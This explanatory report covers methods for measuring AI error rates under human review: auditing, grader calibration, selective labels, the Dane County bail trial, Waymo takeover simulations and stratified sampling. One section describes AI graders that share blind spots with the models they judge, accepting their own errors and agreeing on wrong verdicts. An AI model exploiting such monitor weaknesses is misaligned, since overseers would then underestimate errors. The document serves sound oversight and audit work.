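
### Redoing the case or grading the output

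The procedure above combines two methods because each has a serious weakness. Redoing a case from scratch keeps the auditor independent and works well when there are only a few possible outcomes. But two good programmers will rarely write the same code, so a difference from the AI's version doesn't prove that either is wrong. An auditor who never sees the AI's letter also can't notice a false statement in it.

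Grading the output is faster and catches those faults, but it exposes the auditor to the AI's reasoning. Ghanem recommends that people record their own judgment before they see the machine's, and cites experiments in which this made them rely on the machine less. Ghanem also hypothesizes that this order makes people's mistakes less like the machine's, but considers the question open. An organization that can't use both methods on the whole sample could grade most of it and redo a small part, to estimate how many errors grading alone misses.

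With either method, a disagreement doesn't by itself prove an error. AuntMinnie's *Second image interpretations change patient management* reports on a review of 29 studies with 12,676 second readings of medical images. The second reading differed from the first in 32.2% of cases and was the accurate one in 90.5% of those. Counting every difference as an error by the first reader would therefore give an error rate of 32.2% instead of about 29.1%.

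### When auditors disagree or make mistakes

An audit report should state how often the two auditors agreed before adjudication. The raw percentage is flattering when errors are rare. Two auditors who each flag 10% of drafts at random will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both pass the draft. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

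If the auditors agree on 94% of drafts, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cho and colleagues reached 0.93, which is unusually high, probably in large part because of the 50 pilot cases.

Two auditors can agree and both be wrong. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that a blind second examiner would contradict the first in 81% of the cases where the first wrongly ruled out a match, so the other 19% would look confirmed. The adjudicator should therefore recheck some of the cases on which the auditors agree, and the planted cases are worth including for the same reason.

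With the planted cases, an organization can correct its error rate for the auditors' mistakes. Let p be the share of outputs that auditors judge wrong, s the share of real errors that they detect, and w the share of correct outputs that they wrongly flag. Auditors flag outputs in the same way that reviewers override them, so the formula has the same form as the one for the override rate:

p = e·s + (1 − e)·w

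Solving for e gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

e = (p − w) / (s − w)

Suppose auditors flag 6% of drafts as wrong, detect 80% of real errors and wrongly flag 3% of correct drafts. The true error rate is then (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 3.9%. Out of 10,000 drafts, about 390 would be wrong. The auditors would detect 312 of them and flag 288 correct drafts, so nearly half of their flags would be false.

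When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on w, the share of correct drafts that auditors wrongly flag. If w were 2% instead of 3%, the corrected rate would be 5.1%, and if it were 4%, the rate would be 2.6%. Measuring w that precisely requires many planted cases. It may be less work to have the adjudicator recheck every flagged draft. If that removes all 288 false flags, 312 confirmed errors remain, or 3.1% of drafts. This rate is too low because it leaves out the errors in drafts that the auditors passed. Dividing by s, the share of errors that auditors detect (80%), brings it back to 3.9%.

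False flags distort the reviewers' catch rate even more. Suppose the original reviewers overrode 80% of the wrong drafts and 1% of the correct ones. They would have overridden about 252 of the 600 flagged drafts, so their catch rate would appear to be 42%. Their catch rate among the 312 confirmed errors would be 80%.

That last step assumes that auditors are equally likely to detect errors that reviewers caught and errors that reviewers missed. They probably aren't, because subtle errors are hard for both groups to spot. Suppose reviewers caught 80% of the AI's errors, and auditors detected 90% of those but only 40% of the rest. Auditors would still detect 80% of all errors, so the estimated AI error rate would be correct, but the reviewers' catch rate would appear to be 90%. The planted cases should therefore include subtle errors, ideally ones that reviewers have missed before.

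### The case for AI graders, and how they can mislead

An AI grader is a model that judges another AI's outputs against written criteria. Human auditors might review a few hundred cases a quarter, while a grader can cover every output at a small fraction of the cost per case. An organization can then see error rates for types of case too rare to appear often in a human audit. The grader can also regrade last year's outputs whenever the criteria change.

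*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that graders mainly err by accepting partial evidence as if it fully met a requirement and by imposing requirements that the criteria don't contain. Models with similar overall scores also differed in strictness. An organization that replaces its grader should therefore regrade earlier outputs with the new one, as with a model that labels overrides.

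The bigger danger is that the grader shares the AI's blind spots. Take the insurer's state with weaker review, in which the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong and staff override 4.2%. A grader who misses 60% of the AI's errors and never flags a correct draft will report an error rate of 4%. The manager compares that with the 4.2% override rate and concludes that staff can relax because the AI has improved. In reality, staff approve errors in 6.7% of all drafts.

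Ghanem proposes measuring this problem with the coincident-failure ratio. For a grader, this is the share it misses of the AI's own errors, divided by the share it misses of errors from an independent source. A ratio of 1 means the AI and the grader fail independently. If the insurer's grader misses 60% of the AI's errors but 20% of errors that staff planted, the ratio is 3. An insurer that tested the grader only on planted errors would think it catches 80% of the AI's errors, and would adjust the reported error rate from 4% to 5%, half the true rate of 10%.

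Two systems can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some cases are hard for everyone. Let b be the chance that the AI gets a particular case wrong and t the chance that the grader would miss the error. Averaged over all cases, the share of outputs that are wrong and get past the grader is:

escaped errors = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

Covariance measures how far the two chances rise and fall together. Suppose half of the claims are easy and half are hard. The AI gets 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones wrong, while the grader misses 10% of errors in easy claims and 50% in hard ones. The averages are 10% and 30%, so if the failures were independent, 3% of all drafts would contain an error that the grader missed. The actual figure is 4.6%, because most of the errors are in the hard claims, where the grader misses more. The covariance is the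 difference of 1.6 percentage points.

Ghanem argues that shared training makes this worse, since a model is likely to accept the kinds of mistakes that a similar model makes. According to Ghanem's summary, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges favor models that resemble them. If errors keep becoming more alike, a grader could miss a growing share of them as it and the model it grades improve, and the measured error rate would fall faster than the true one.

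Having a model grade itself looks especially risky, although organizations do it. Anthropic, for example, had Claude judge Claude's success. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each accepted its own errors more readily than the other models' errors, so hiding the author's name doesn't solve the problem for AI graders.

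Using a different model for the second review helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a 52.2% overlap between the defects found by two reviews from the same model, compared with 37–46% for reviews from different models. But different models can still share their worst mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a specialized grading model was confident but wrong. General-purpose language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% predicted from their usual habits.

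Adding graders helps less than their number suggests when their errors are correlated. A group of k graders with an average error correlation of r is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)·r) independent graders. The nine graders in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent graders. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders, and found that varying the model family, prompt style or training run didn't remove the shared errors.

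### Calibrating a grader on human-checked cases

An AI grader can still be useful if people check its accuracy on outputs from the AI being measured. The organization draws a random sample of current outputs, has human auditors re-review them blind, and runs the grader on the same sample. Comparing the grader's verdicts with the auditors' gives the grader's s and w, which go into the Rogan–Gladen formula together with its verdicts on all the other outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this method and gives a confidence interval for the result.

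The calibration has to be redone when the AI changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with a single shared calibration put it 33 points behind. The grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with s − w at only 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this difference, so a value close to zero magnifies every mistake in the calibration.

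After an update, an AI may also be a different model. Suppose the insurer's grader detected 80% of errors last year and wrongly flagged 2% of correct drafts. The new version is wrong just as often, 10% of the time, but its errors are subtler and the grader detects only 40% of them. The share of drafts the grader flags falls from 9.8% to 5.8%. With last year's calibration, the formula gives an error rate of 4.9%, so the AI seems to have halved its errors. With a new calibration, the formula gives 10%.

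Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human verdicts and uses the grader only to adjust them:

estimated error rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate in the sample)

If auditors find that 10% of the sampled drafts are wrong, and the grader flags 6.5% of the sample but only 5.8% of all drafts, then the sample was probably a little harder than usual. With λ at 0.6, the estimate becomes 9.6%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is useless, λ is near zero, which leaves just the human result. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula. However, PPI++ can't make up for a bad grader. In the biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times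 the true difference.

PPI++ needs a new human-checked sample for each version of the AI, and any mistakes the human auditors make carry over into the estimate. The grader can narrow the margin of error, but people still have to establish the error rate itself. Ghanem recommends measuring shared failures again whenever either model changes, and separately for each type of error, because a grader may be good at spotting wrong sums and poor at spotting a misread exclusion clause. If the grader's figures change suddenly between calibrations, it is best to bring the next human audit forward.

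## Measuring AI errors by what happened afterwards

In outcome follow-up, an organization judges an AI's output by what happened afterwards, rather than by the opinion of an auditor or AI grader. This is possible for some decisions. For example, the organization can check whether a borrower repaid or defaulted, whether a released defendant committed a new crime, whether a code change worked or brought down the website, or whether a patient recovered or came to harm.

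Earlier answers can't sway outcomes, and an organization that already records outcomes can often check every case instead of a sample. Outcomes make a good standard when they are known soon after the decision, are easy to recognize, reflect what the decision was meant to achieve, and can be seen whatever the reviewer decided. Few kinds of work meet all these conditions. An insurer, for example, learns that it wrongly refused some claims when customers appeal, but many customers never appeal.

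### Delay, chance, proxies and decisions that change the outcome

Some outcomes take years to appear. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) studied calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Their outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days of the call. If an AI had advised on those calls, its error rate would have described the AI as it was two years earlier. Delay also makes recent loans look too good, because new borrowers have had less time to default. A lender can avoid this by counting defaults over the same period for every loan, such as the first 12 months.

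A sound decision can turn out badly by chance. Suppose a lender is willing to make loans with a 5% risk of default, and its AI approves 1,000 of them. Even if the AI estimated every risk correctly, about 50 borrowers will default, and chance could easily make the number anything from 37 to 64. If each default counts as an AI error, e is about 5%, but no reviewer with the same information could have identified those 50 borrowers in advance. An error rate based on outcomes can therefore exceed the override rate even when the AI and its reviewers perform well. A fairer test compares the default rate across a large group of loans with the risk the lender meant to accept.

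The recorded outcome may also be a poor proxy, as past spending was for illness in the US healthcare algorithm. Guerdan and colleagues list other common proxies, including rearrest for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness and a supervisor's review for job performance. Even with a longer follow-up, rearrest leaves out crimes that the police never solve, and it can rise because the police patrol a neighborhood more heavily.

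Finally, decisions can change the outcome. If an AI warns that a patient is deteriorating and a nurse acts in time, the patient recovers and the warning looks like a false alarm, so the AI appears less accurate when staff respond well. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a treatment program that improves patients' health but raises the cost of their care. The same decision can therefore improve the real goal, health, while worsening the proxy, cost.

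### The selective labels problem in a loan example

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. For example, a lender observes repayment only when it extends credit, and a court observes misconduct before trial only when it grants bail (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*).

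Suppose a lender's AI recommends approving 1,000 applications. Loan officers approve 900 of them and override the AI by refusing the other 100. Of the 900 borrowers, 36 default. To keep the example simple, a recommendation to approve counts as wrong if the applicant defaults or would have defaulted if given the loan. The table shows two possibilities that fit these records equally well.

| | Skilled overrides | Random overrides |
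| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaults among the 900 loans made | 36 (4.0%) | 36 (4.0%) |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 40 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| AI error rate (e) | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Catch rate (h) | 53% | 10% |
| Mistaken-override rate (f) | 6.5% | 10% |
| Override rate (O) | 10% | 10% |
| Missed errors | 3.6% | 3.6% |

In one case the officers stop more than half of the bad loans, and in the other they do no better than chance. The lender can't tell which is true, because when an officer overrides "approve", the loan is never made and there is no repayment record to show whether the AI was right.

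Overriding a "refuse" recommendation has the opposite effect. If an officer lends against the AI's advice, repayment will show who was right, whereas if the officer follows the advice, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

The lender can still measure missed errors among the recommended approvals by counting the loans that defaulted. But it can't treat the default rate on the loans it made as the AI's error rate. Suppose 7.6% of recommended approvals would default in each of two years, but the officers pay less attention in the second year and override only 40 applications, 10 of which would have defaulted. Of the 960 loans made, 66 default, so the default rate rises from 4.0% to 6.9%. A manager who took this as the AI's error rate would blame the AI for the officers' less careful review.

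### Bounds on the AI error rate

The lender can work out the lowest and highest possible values of e without assuming anything about the refused applicants. The error rate e is 3.6% if all 100 would have repaid and 13.6% if all 100 would have defaulted. The range is 10 percentage points wide because the officers overrode 10% of the recommendations.

So outcomes reveal more about recommended approvals as the override rate falls. In the second year of the example, when officers override 4%, e must lie between 6.6% and 10.6%. The two years' ranges overlap, so the lender can't tell whether the AI changed, although it knows that missed errors rose from 3.6% to 6.6%. If officers overrode only 1% of approvals, the lender would know e to within one point, apart from chance. An organization that worries about rubber-stamped approvals can therefore make good use of outcomes.

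The same reasoning gives a nearly useless range for recommended refusals. Suppose the AI recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, officers lend to 50 of them anyway, and 45 of those repay. The share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 4.5% to 99.5%.

To get a single figure, the lender could assume that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved ones with the same income, debts and credit history. Statisticians call this a missing-at-random assumption. It fails if officers refused people for good reasons that aren't in the data, such as an evasive answer on the phone. The lender also needs approved applicants similar to each refused one, and there may be none. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there is no data on what similar defendants did once released.

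De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating such refusals as correct when experts consistently agree on them. That can be reasonable for training a model, but it is circular in an audit of human review because it assumes the reviewers are right. Blind re-review of the refused applications is a better fallback, though it replaces the missing outcomes with opinions.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

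Officers often differ in how readily they approve loans. If applications reach them at random, a lenient officer's results can fill in part of what a strict officer's refusals hide. Suppose each of two officers receives 1,000 applications that the AI recommended approving:

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides | 200 | 50 |
| Loans made | 800 | 950 |
| Defaults | 24 | 54 |
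| Possible range of e | 2.4% to 22.4% | 5.4% to 10.4% |

Because the applications arrived at random, e should be about the same for both officers, so the lenient officer's narrower range applies to the strict one too. The strict officer missed errors in 2.4% of applications, so that officer's catch rate must be between 56% and 77%. At least 120 of the 200 people refused would have repaid.

Getting an exact error rate from the comparison takes a much stronger assumption. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, analyze when it is possible. With two officers, their formula becomes:

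e = difference in defaults / difference in loans made

Here that is 30 / 150, or 20%. The formula is valid only if an applicant's risk of default is unrelated to how much their chance of a loan depends on which officer they get. This condition can't hold in this example, because e is at most 10.4%. The applicants whose loans depend on the officer are mostly borderline cases, and they are riskier than the rest. Chen and colleagues describe the assumptions behind exact answers as too strong for many settings, and derive bounds to use when those assumptions fail.

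Even the bounds are misleading if the strict officer gets the harder applications, or if officers affect repayment in some way other than by granting the loan, such as by setting different interest rates. Some courts assign cases almost at random, so researchers have made similar comparisons between bail judges, including to study how judges override recommendations.

### Random assignment and the Dane County trial

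The lender could also make some of the loans that its officers refused, accepting the losses from any defaults. If it picked 20 of the 100 at random and 8 defaulted, it would estimate that 40% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, though with so few loans the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. This estimate assumes only that the choice was random and that the lender handled these loans like any others. A court can't reasonably release defendants whom a judge considers dangerous just to see what happens, but it can randomize whether the judge sees the recommendation.

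*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports on such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first court appearance, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can sign a promise to return, known as a signature bond. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, using nine factors that cover age and criminal history but not race or gender. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. This system is much simpler than a modern AI model, but the judge's task of accepting or rejecting a recommendation is the same.

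The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. They computed it in the other cases too, so they could compare it with the judge's decision in both groups. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) give the counts in an earlier version of the paper:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
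| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Disagreement | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

The judge disagreed with the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points less often when they saw it (standard error 2.0 points), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cases where the recommendation was hidden show how often the judge, deciding independently, differed from the PSA, much as a blind re-review would. Those disagreements weren't overrides, because the judge hadn't seen the recommendation.

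The lower rate came from the judge agreeing with the recommendations more often after seeing them, not from better recommendations. Randomization made the two groups of cases comparable, so the recommendations should have been about equally accurate in both. The PSA also recommended cash bail about equally often, in 36.5% of the cases where its recommendation was hidden from the judge and 35.3% of those where it was shown.

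To find out whether this made the judge's decisions better or worse, the researchers had to deal with selective labels. They counted two kinds of decision as errors: giving a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime, and imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed one under a signature bond. Only the first kind can be observed, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate how much the groups differ in how often the second occurs.

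Suppose 75% of the people in each group would stay out of trouble under a signature bond. In the hidden group, the judge gives a signature bond to people who make up 58% of all cases and stay out of trouble, which leaves 17% who get cash bail unnecessarily. In the shown group, the corresponding figures are 60% and 15%. Unnecessary bail is 2 points lower, and it would be 2 points lower even if the true share were 80% instead of 75%. The unknown share cancels out:

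difference in error rate = difference in signature bonds followed by a new crime − difference in signature bonds not followed by one

Each term is a share of all cases in the group, and each difference is the shown group minus the hidden group.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the PSA's recommendation made no statistically significant difference to the judge's overall error rate or to the rate of either kind of error. The judge imposed cash bail 25.2% of the time with the recommendation hidden and 25.6% with it shown, so seeing the PSA seems to have changed who got cash bail more than how many people did. A separate analysis of the cases in which the judge went against the PSA gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that the judge's overrides were not necessarily correct.

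The researchers could not measure the PSA's error rate exactly, because nobody could observe what people given cash bail would have done under a signature bond. They calculated bounds instead, which show that following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions. If an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime, the judge alone does better than the PSA alone. Below that ratio, the result is ambiguous. The language model Llama 3, which the researchers tested on the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

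The trial is good evidence that people can disagree with a system less often even though its recommendations are no more accurate. It doesn't show that the judge stopped paying attention, since a careful judge might also give some weight to new information. It also doesn't show whether the judge overrode the PSA less after months of using it, because it compares cases with and without a recommendation and doesn't track changes over time.

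The finding on accuracy is also less certain than the finding on disagreement. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and these interim results cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. The researchers present them as an illustration of their method. The definition of an error is also narrow, because imposing cash bail counts as correct if the person would commit a crime with or without it, even though the bail prevented nothing. The same judge handled both groups, so seeing recommendations in some cases could have influenced decisions in the cases where they were hidden. The researchers limited the analysis to first arrests to make this less likely.

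### Simulating what would have followed

When an override prevents an outcome, a simulation can sometimes show what would have happened. A software team can run a rejected code change on a test copy of its system. This is harder for developers of self-driving cars. During tests, a safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over if the car seems about to make a mistake. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped by itself.

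Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published its method in 2020. As Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain, it has four steps:

1. Start from the car's position and motion just before the takeover, and run its driving software on the recorded sensor data to see where it would have gone.
2. Check whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road.
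3. If so, replace that person's recorded path with a prediction of how they would have braked or swerved in response to the simulated car.
4. If the two still touch, estimate how severe the collision would have been from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step is needed because other people would have been reacting to a different situation if the safety driver hadn't taken over. Suppose a Waymo car begins to slow for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps up speed. The driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car slows down and the car behind, which moves as it did in the recording, runs into it, although a real driver would probably have braked too.

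Waymo reran the takeovers with the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would have looked better partly because engineers had learned from those takeovers. Anyone who reruns overridden cases to measure past errors should also use the original version.

The data cover 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles. The vehicles had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and simulations predicted 29 more without the takeovers. If the simulations are right, takeovers prevented about six in ten contacts, including five of the eight most serious. Counting only the actual contacts would have made the software look much safer than it was. But a contact isn't always the software's mistake, and nearly all of the 47 involved an error or traffic violation by another person.

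The simulation showed no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers. Waymo counted every exit from automated driving, and only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons, so the lack of contact doesn't mean the overrides were mistaken. California used to require companies to report such exits, but its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement in its 2026 rules. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included too many routine events. Companies now report takeovers only when the driver responds to a relevant system failure.

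Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive." The main uncertainty is how other people would have reacted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also identifies this as critical to the results. Waymo's models gave one response to each situation, although real drivers vary in how fast they react. Waymo used the models only when the second step found an overlap, so the models could rule out a suspected collision but not discover one that this step had missed.

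Waymo still uses simulated collisions when it decides whether to release new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria for approving a release. One is the predicted collision rate per million miles, which combines actual and simulated collisions and near misses. Waymo breaks this rate down by severity and compares it with a human benchmark and with earlier releases. After deployment, it checks its predictions against what happens on the road. The cars have no safety driver to take over, so Waymo can see which crashes actually happen. Quartz (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes. However, the taxis drive only on city streets that Waymo has already mapped.

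Simulators that learn from recorded data can inherit the selective labels problem. A lender that wanted to simulate repayment could train its model only on the borrowers it approved. World models for self-driving, which generate video of what might happen next on the road, have a similar problem. They learn mostly from drives that ended safely, partly because safety drivers step in before a conflict becomes a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two of them, Vista and GEM, on 100 real accidents, starting half a second before impact. Vista predicted a collision in only 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In the other cases, the generated video showed, for example, the other vehicle vanishing or the car slowing down when it should have kept going.

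A third model, which the researchers trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, predicted 86% of the collisions. It also predicted collisions in 8% of the safe clips from the same collection of videos, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. False predictions at that rate could seriously distort an audit of takeovers. If 10 of 10,000 takeovers had prevented a collision, a simulator with those rates would correctly identify about 9 of them, but it would also predict a collision in roughly 800 of the others. Waymo's 2020 method doesn't rely on generated video, so we can't infer much about its accuracy from these figures. But any simulator used to measure AI errors needs to be tested, like an AI grader, on cases with known outcomes, including both accidents and uneventful drives.

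## Choosing which cases to audit, and how many

Checking an output properly can take longer than the original review, so organizations usually check only some outputs. If auditors check only those that someone has already objected to, such as drafts that staff overrode, refusals that customers appealed or decisions that drew a complaint, they will find many errors but miss the ones that nobody noticed.

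Suppose the insurer checks all 420 overridden drafts from the period of weaker review and finds 330 wrong. It now knows that staff caught errors in 3.3% of the 10,000 drafts. But any number of the 9,580 approved drafts could be wrong, so the AI error rate (e) could be anywhere from 3.3% to 99.1%, and the catch rate (h) anywhere from 3% to 100%.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the more reliable examination that would show whether the test was right. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a scan for cancer. Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of them and find cancer in 50. They take biopsies from only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find cancer in 5.

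Among the people who had biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had biopsies, so the scan probably missed about 50 cancers rather than 5. Scaling up both groups to include people who weren't biopsied gives about 67 detected cancers out of 117, or 57%. The same correction lowers the scan's false alarm rate from 42% to 9%. Similarly, an audit made up mostly of overridden drafts makes reviewers seem to catch a larger share of errors, and override a larger share of correct work, than they do.

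Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that it assumes the decision to verify depended only on the test result. That may be false for the scans, since someone who has a biopsy despite a normal scan probably has other symptoms, and the data can't show whether the assumption holds. An organization that draws its own audit sample doesn't need this assumption, because it can choose cases at random within each group.

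Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors had not recognized. It also cites a later review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

De Groot and colleagues also warn against checking the two groups by different standards. In a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, patients with a positive result had an X-ray. Some with a negative result did too, but most only had a follow-up phone call. When de Groot and colleagues used the X-rays from the negative group to correct the figures, the share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. The insurer would make the same mistake if it had experts re-review overridden drafts but counted approved drafts as correct whenever the customer didn't complain.

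Checking only overrides leaves less uncertainty about how often the AI is wrong when reviewers override almost everything. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two hospitals in Riyadh where physicians overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million medication alerts. Two pharmacists judged 307 of the overrides and, as in Cho and colleagues' study, none of the accepted alerts. Leaving out the accepted alerts adds at most 4.8 percentage points of uncertainty about how many alerts were wrong, compared with up to 95.8 points for the insurer, whose staff approve 95.8% of drafts.

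### Appeals and a random sample in Medicare Advantage

US health insurance shows how far disputed cases can differ from the rest. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment in advance, and patients can appeal a denial. Insurers make these decisions, and some use AI to review requests, but none of the figures below isolates AI's effect.

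Six large insurers overturned 67% of the standard denials that people appealed in 2025, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives a figure of 80.7% for 2024. The two figures cover different sets of insurers and requests, so they don't show that insurers improved. Either figure might suggest that most denials are wrong.

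*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) found a much lower rate in a random sample of 247 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Expert reviewers estimated that 13.3% of denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). The difference in dates doesn't explain the gap, because insurers also overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in 2019.

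One likely explanation is that people appeal when they have a strong case. In 2024 they appealed only 11.5% of denials. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends documents that were missing the first time, and in those cases the original denial may have been reasonable. However, the 13.3% is probably somewhat low, because a single physician could decide that a treatment was unnecessary and the denial was right, but a panel of three had to agree that a treatment was necessary.

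Appeals can make wrong denials look more or less common than they are. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Applying the 80.7% overturn rate to all of them would give 3.3 million wrong denials, while counting only the denials that insurers overturned on appeal would give about 380,000. If the rate from the 2019 sample still held, the number would be about 545,000. The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that insurers had reversed only 343 of the sampled week's 1,631 wrong denials within three months, so counting reversals would have missed about four in five.

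The overturn rate also varies greatly by type of care. In June 2024, patients appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities, and insurers overturned 95% of the denials they appealed, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. For long-term acute care hospitals, insurers overturned only 36%, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. The overall rate could rise or fall just because different patients appealed. The inspector general reasonably says the 95% rate raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed, but finding out how many of those were wrong would require auditing a sample of them.

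Even the 2019 sample contains no approvals, so it can't show how often insurers approved requests they should have denied.

### A stratified audit, worked in full

A stratified audit covers both sides. The organization divides its outputs into groups, called strata, draws cases at random from each and scales the results back up. The insurer needs at least two strata, overridden drafts and approved drafts. Suppose its auditors check 210 of the first and 500 of the second:

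| | Overridden | Approved | All drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts | 420 | 9,580 | 10,000 |
| Checked | 210 | 500 | 710 |
| Found wrong | 165 (78.6%) | 35 (7.0%) | 200 |
| Drafts that each checked draft represents | 2 | 19.16 | |
| Estimated wrong | 330 | 671 | 1,001 |
| Estimated correct | 90 | 8,909 | 8,999 |

The estimated numbers give all the rates:

- AI error rate: e = 1,001 / 10,000 = 10.0%
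- Catch rate: h = 330 / 1,001 = 33%
- Mistaken-override rate: f = 90 / 8,999 = 1.0%
- Missed errors: 671 / 10,000 = 6.7%

Without scaling up, the 710 checked drafts would give an error rate of 28% (200 of 710) and a catch rate of 83% (165 of 200). The reviewers would look as vigilant as they were at the start, although they now miss two-thirds of the errors.

Published audits sometimes leave this step out. Alsaidan and colleagues checked roughly equal numbers of most types of alert, although warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of the total, and reported that 79% of the overrides they checked were appropriate. Weighting each type by its number of overrides raises that to about 87%. The HHS Office of Inspector General did weight its results. It had taken relatively few cases from the insurers with the most denials, to avoid burdening them with requests for files. Each case from the two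 largest insurers therefore represented about 104 denials, compared with about 21 for each case from the nine smallest.

Chance affects the result too. For a share p found in a random sample of n cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The 7.0% found among 500 approved drafts has a margin of 2.2 percentage points, so the true share is plausibly between 4.8% and 9.2%, or about 456 to 885 missed errors. Adding the 330 caught errors puts e between 7.9% and 12.1%, and h between 27% and 42%. Uncertainty about the overridden drafts barely widens these ranges, because there are few of those drafts and the auditors checked half of them.

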